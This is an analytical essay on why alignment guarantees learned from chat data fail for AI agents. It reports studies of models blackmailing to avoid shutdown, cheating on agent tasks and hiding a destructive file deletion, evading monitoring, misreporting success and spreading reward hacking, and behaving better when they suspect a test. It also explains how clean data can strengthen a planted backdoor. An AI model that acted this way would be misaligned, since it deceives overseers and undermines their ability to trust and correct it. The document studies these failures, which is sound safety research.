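The theorems in this literature describe how a policy performs on prompts like those in the data. Most assume that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that each gets a single response. Developers now also use language models as agents that carry out long tasks, use software tools and read other agents' writing. Several studies from 2026 show how far behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another. Because developers train current models with a combination of methods, such as supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, these studies test the assumption that use resembles the data, not DPO or any other single estimator.

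Coverage concerns the possible responses to prompts in the data, so it doesn't solve the problem of prompts missing from the data. Suppose two policies behave identically in every chat but differently whenever they control software tools. They have the same loss, win rate and regret on a dataset of chats, so a consistent method can converge to either one.

If rewards were exactly linear in a fixed list of features, as Liu, Lu and Sun assume, comparisons from chats could in theory determine the rewards of an agent's actions too. But the developer would have no comparisons of those actions to check whether linearity holds for them.

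Long tasks create a further difficulty, because an agent's actions affect what it reads next. Tuning the policy therefore changes the distribution of its inputs. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of steps. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, it does so at least once in 39% of 50-step tasks.

### From chats to agents

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. The paper reports that such data had been enough for models used mainly for chat.

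To see what would close the gap, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different datasets. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, keeping only answers in which the model behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
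| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate set of automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on those audits.

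Kutasov and colleagues regard blackmail in the tests as one symptom of a broader failure, and they think training on similar cases fixes only that symptom. The training cases and the tests came from nearly the same distribution, so a better score shows only that the model learned that distribution. A model could get the same score by learning to act ethically in general or by learning to refuse whenever a scenario combines a strong goal with an unethical shortcut, and only a different kind of scenario can distinguish the two. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to the tests is risky because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect.

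The wording of the answers in the advice data mattered as well as the topic. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also improved behaviour outside the training data, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training helped slightly too, even though the model never needed the tools.

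When the researchers selected training answers with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, they got worse results than with an AI judge. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about what counts as good behaviour for an agent. A theorem bounding the model's average error on chats would not have ruled out that problem.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on older, mid-sized or small models, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less encouraging overall in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement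 rather than a measurement, but it is compatible with the experiments, in which the effects of training carried over for some datasets and not for others.

What a model generalises from fine-tuning can also depend on earlier stages of training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. The fine-tuning data alone therefore did not determine how the models behaved elsewhere, so nobody could have predicted that behaviour from a theorem about those data.

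Training against a benchmark does sometimes improve behaviour outside that benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. Perhaps the methods generalised because each had to improve several benchmarks at once, or because the problems were narrower than the one Kutasov and colleagues studied.

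### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data, which developers often expect it to dilute. They told the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

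Longer training does not explain the result. The model still gave no German answers when trained for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the effect was greatest when 30% came from the German-speaking model, and it disappeared when all or none did.

The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when they replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers under a normal instruction. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under the normal instruction, so an ordinary test would have missed the change.

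Their explanation is a regression with two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either, and regularisation favours the task. Clean lists have the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The model then shows a fraction

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

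of the trait in a chat with Michael. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar their tasks are, and a and c set the strength of the regularisation. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones.

This doesn't contradict large-sample theory, which assumes that the distribution stays the same as the number of observations grows. Adding only clean examples changes the distribution and, with it, the influence of each poisoned example. When both kinds of data accumulate, L approaches 1, so the estimate in this regression converges to the complete backdoor. A consistent method will recover the association between the name and the German because that association is real in the data.

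The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, with data built to produce the effect, so they show that it can happen but not how often it does. Dilution helped in earlier work on preference data, cited by Clarke and colleagues, in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons did not produce a backdoor that worked on all prompts. Still, a developer who merges comparisons from several suppliers could create the conditions for the effect if one supplier's annotators share a bias and its prompts share a recognisable format. Checking each supplier's data separately might not reveal the problem.

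### Rates of cheating on agent tasks

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat as agents. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which each model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash it was 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

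These rates don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to reveal cheating and weighted them equally. A model that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a mean rate of 0.8%. If tasks of that kind made up half of a company's work, the model would cheat on 10% of the company's tasks.

The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more often.

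Records of real use come closer to a population rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. The random error is about 0.3 percentage points. But the sessions came from one public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work, and other users may give agents different tasks. Collections of complaints are less useful for estimating a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported but doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

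Agents that work together also violate the assumption of independence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time would miss most of this cheating, but testing them together gives less information than the number of agents suggests. If the correlation between any two agents were 0.1, an average over all 256 would be about as precise as an average over ten independent agents.

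### Evaluation awareness

A developer could try to solve these problems with tests that closely imitate real use, but this works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in the real situation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

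Considering the possibility need not change what a model does. The test result is biased if two things are true: the model suspects a test more often during tests than in use, and it behaves differently when it does. If the failure rates with and without suspicion are otherwise the same in both settings,

test failure rate − failure rate in use = (s_test − s_use) · (f₁ − f₀),

where s is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, f₁ is its failure rate when it does, and f₀ is its failure rate when it doesn't. The figure of 96% is an estimate of s_test alone.

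A small experiment suggests that f₁ and f₀ can differ greatly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment, chosen because the models cheated in it.

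Suppose a model fails 7% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 10% of cases in real use. The measured failure rate is 8% in testing, but the rate in use is 31%. With 10,000 test runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about half a percentage point on either side of 8%. More runs would narrow the interval without moving it towards 31%.

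The problem is worse for rare failures. A held-out safety test with 300,000 trials and no failures supports an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only 12,000 show how it behaves without suspicion, and they support an upper limit of 1 in 4,000. That limit also assumes that the 12,000 trials are typical of real use, but they may be the simplest ones, which gave the model the least reason to suspect a test.

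In principle, a developer could correct the bias by giving more weight to the cases without suspicion, much as the importance-weighted estimator reweights responses. But the developer would need enough of these cases and a way to identify them. If the model were suspicious in every case, there would be none to reweight. Researchers usually look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A model may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can.

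Tests can miss failures for other reasons too, such as not covering the scenario in which a failure later occurs in use. After incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by breaking the rules.
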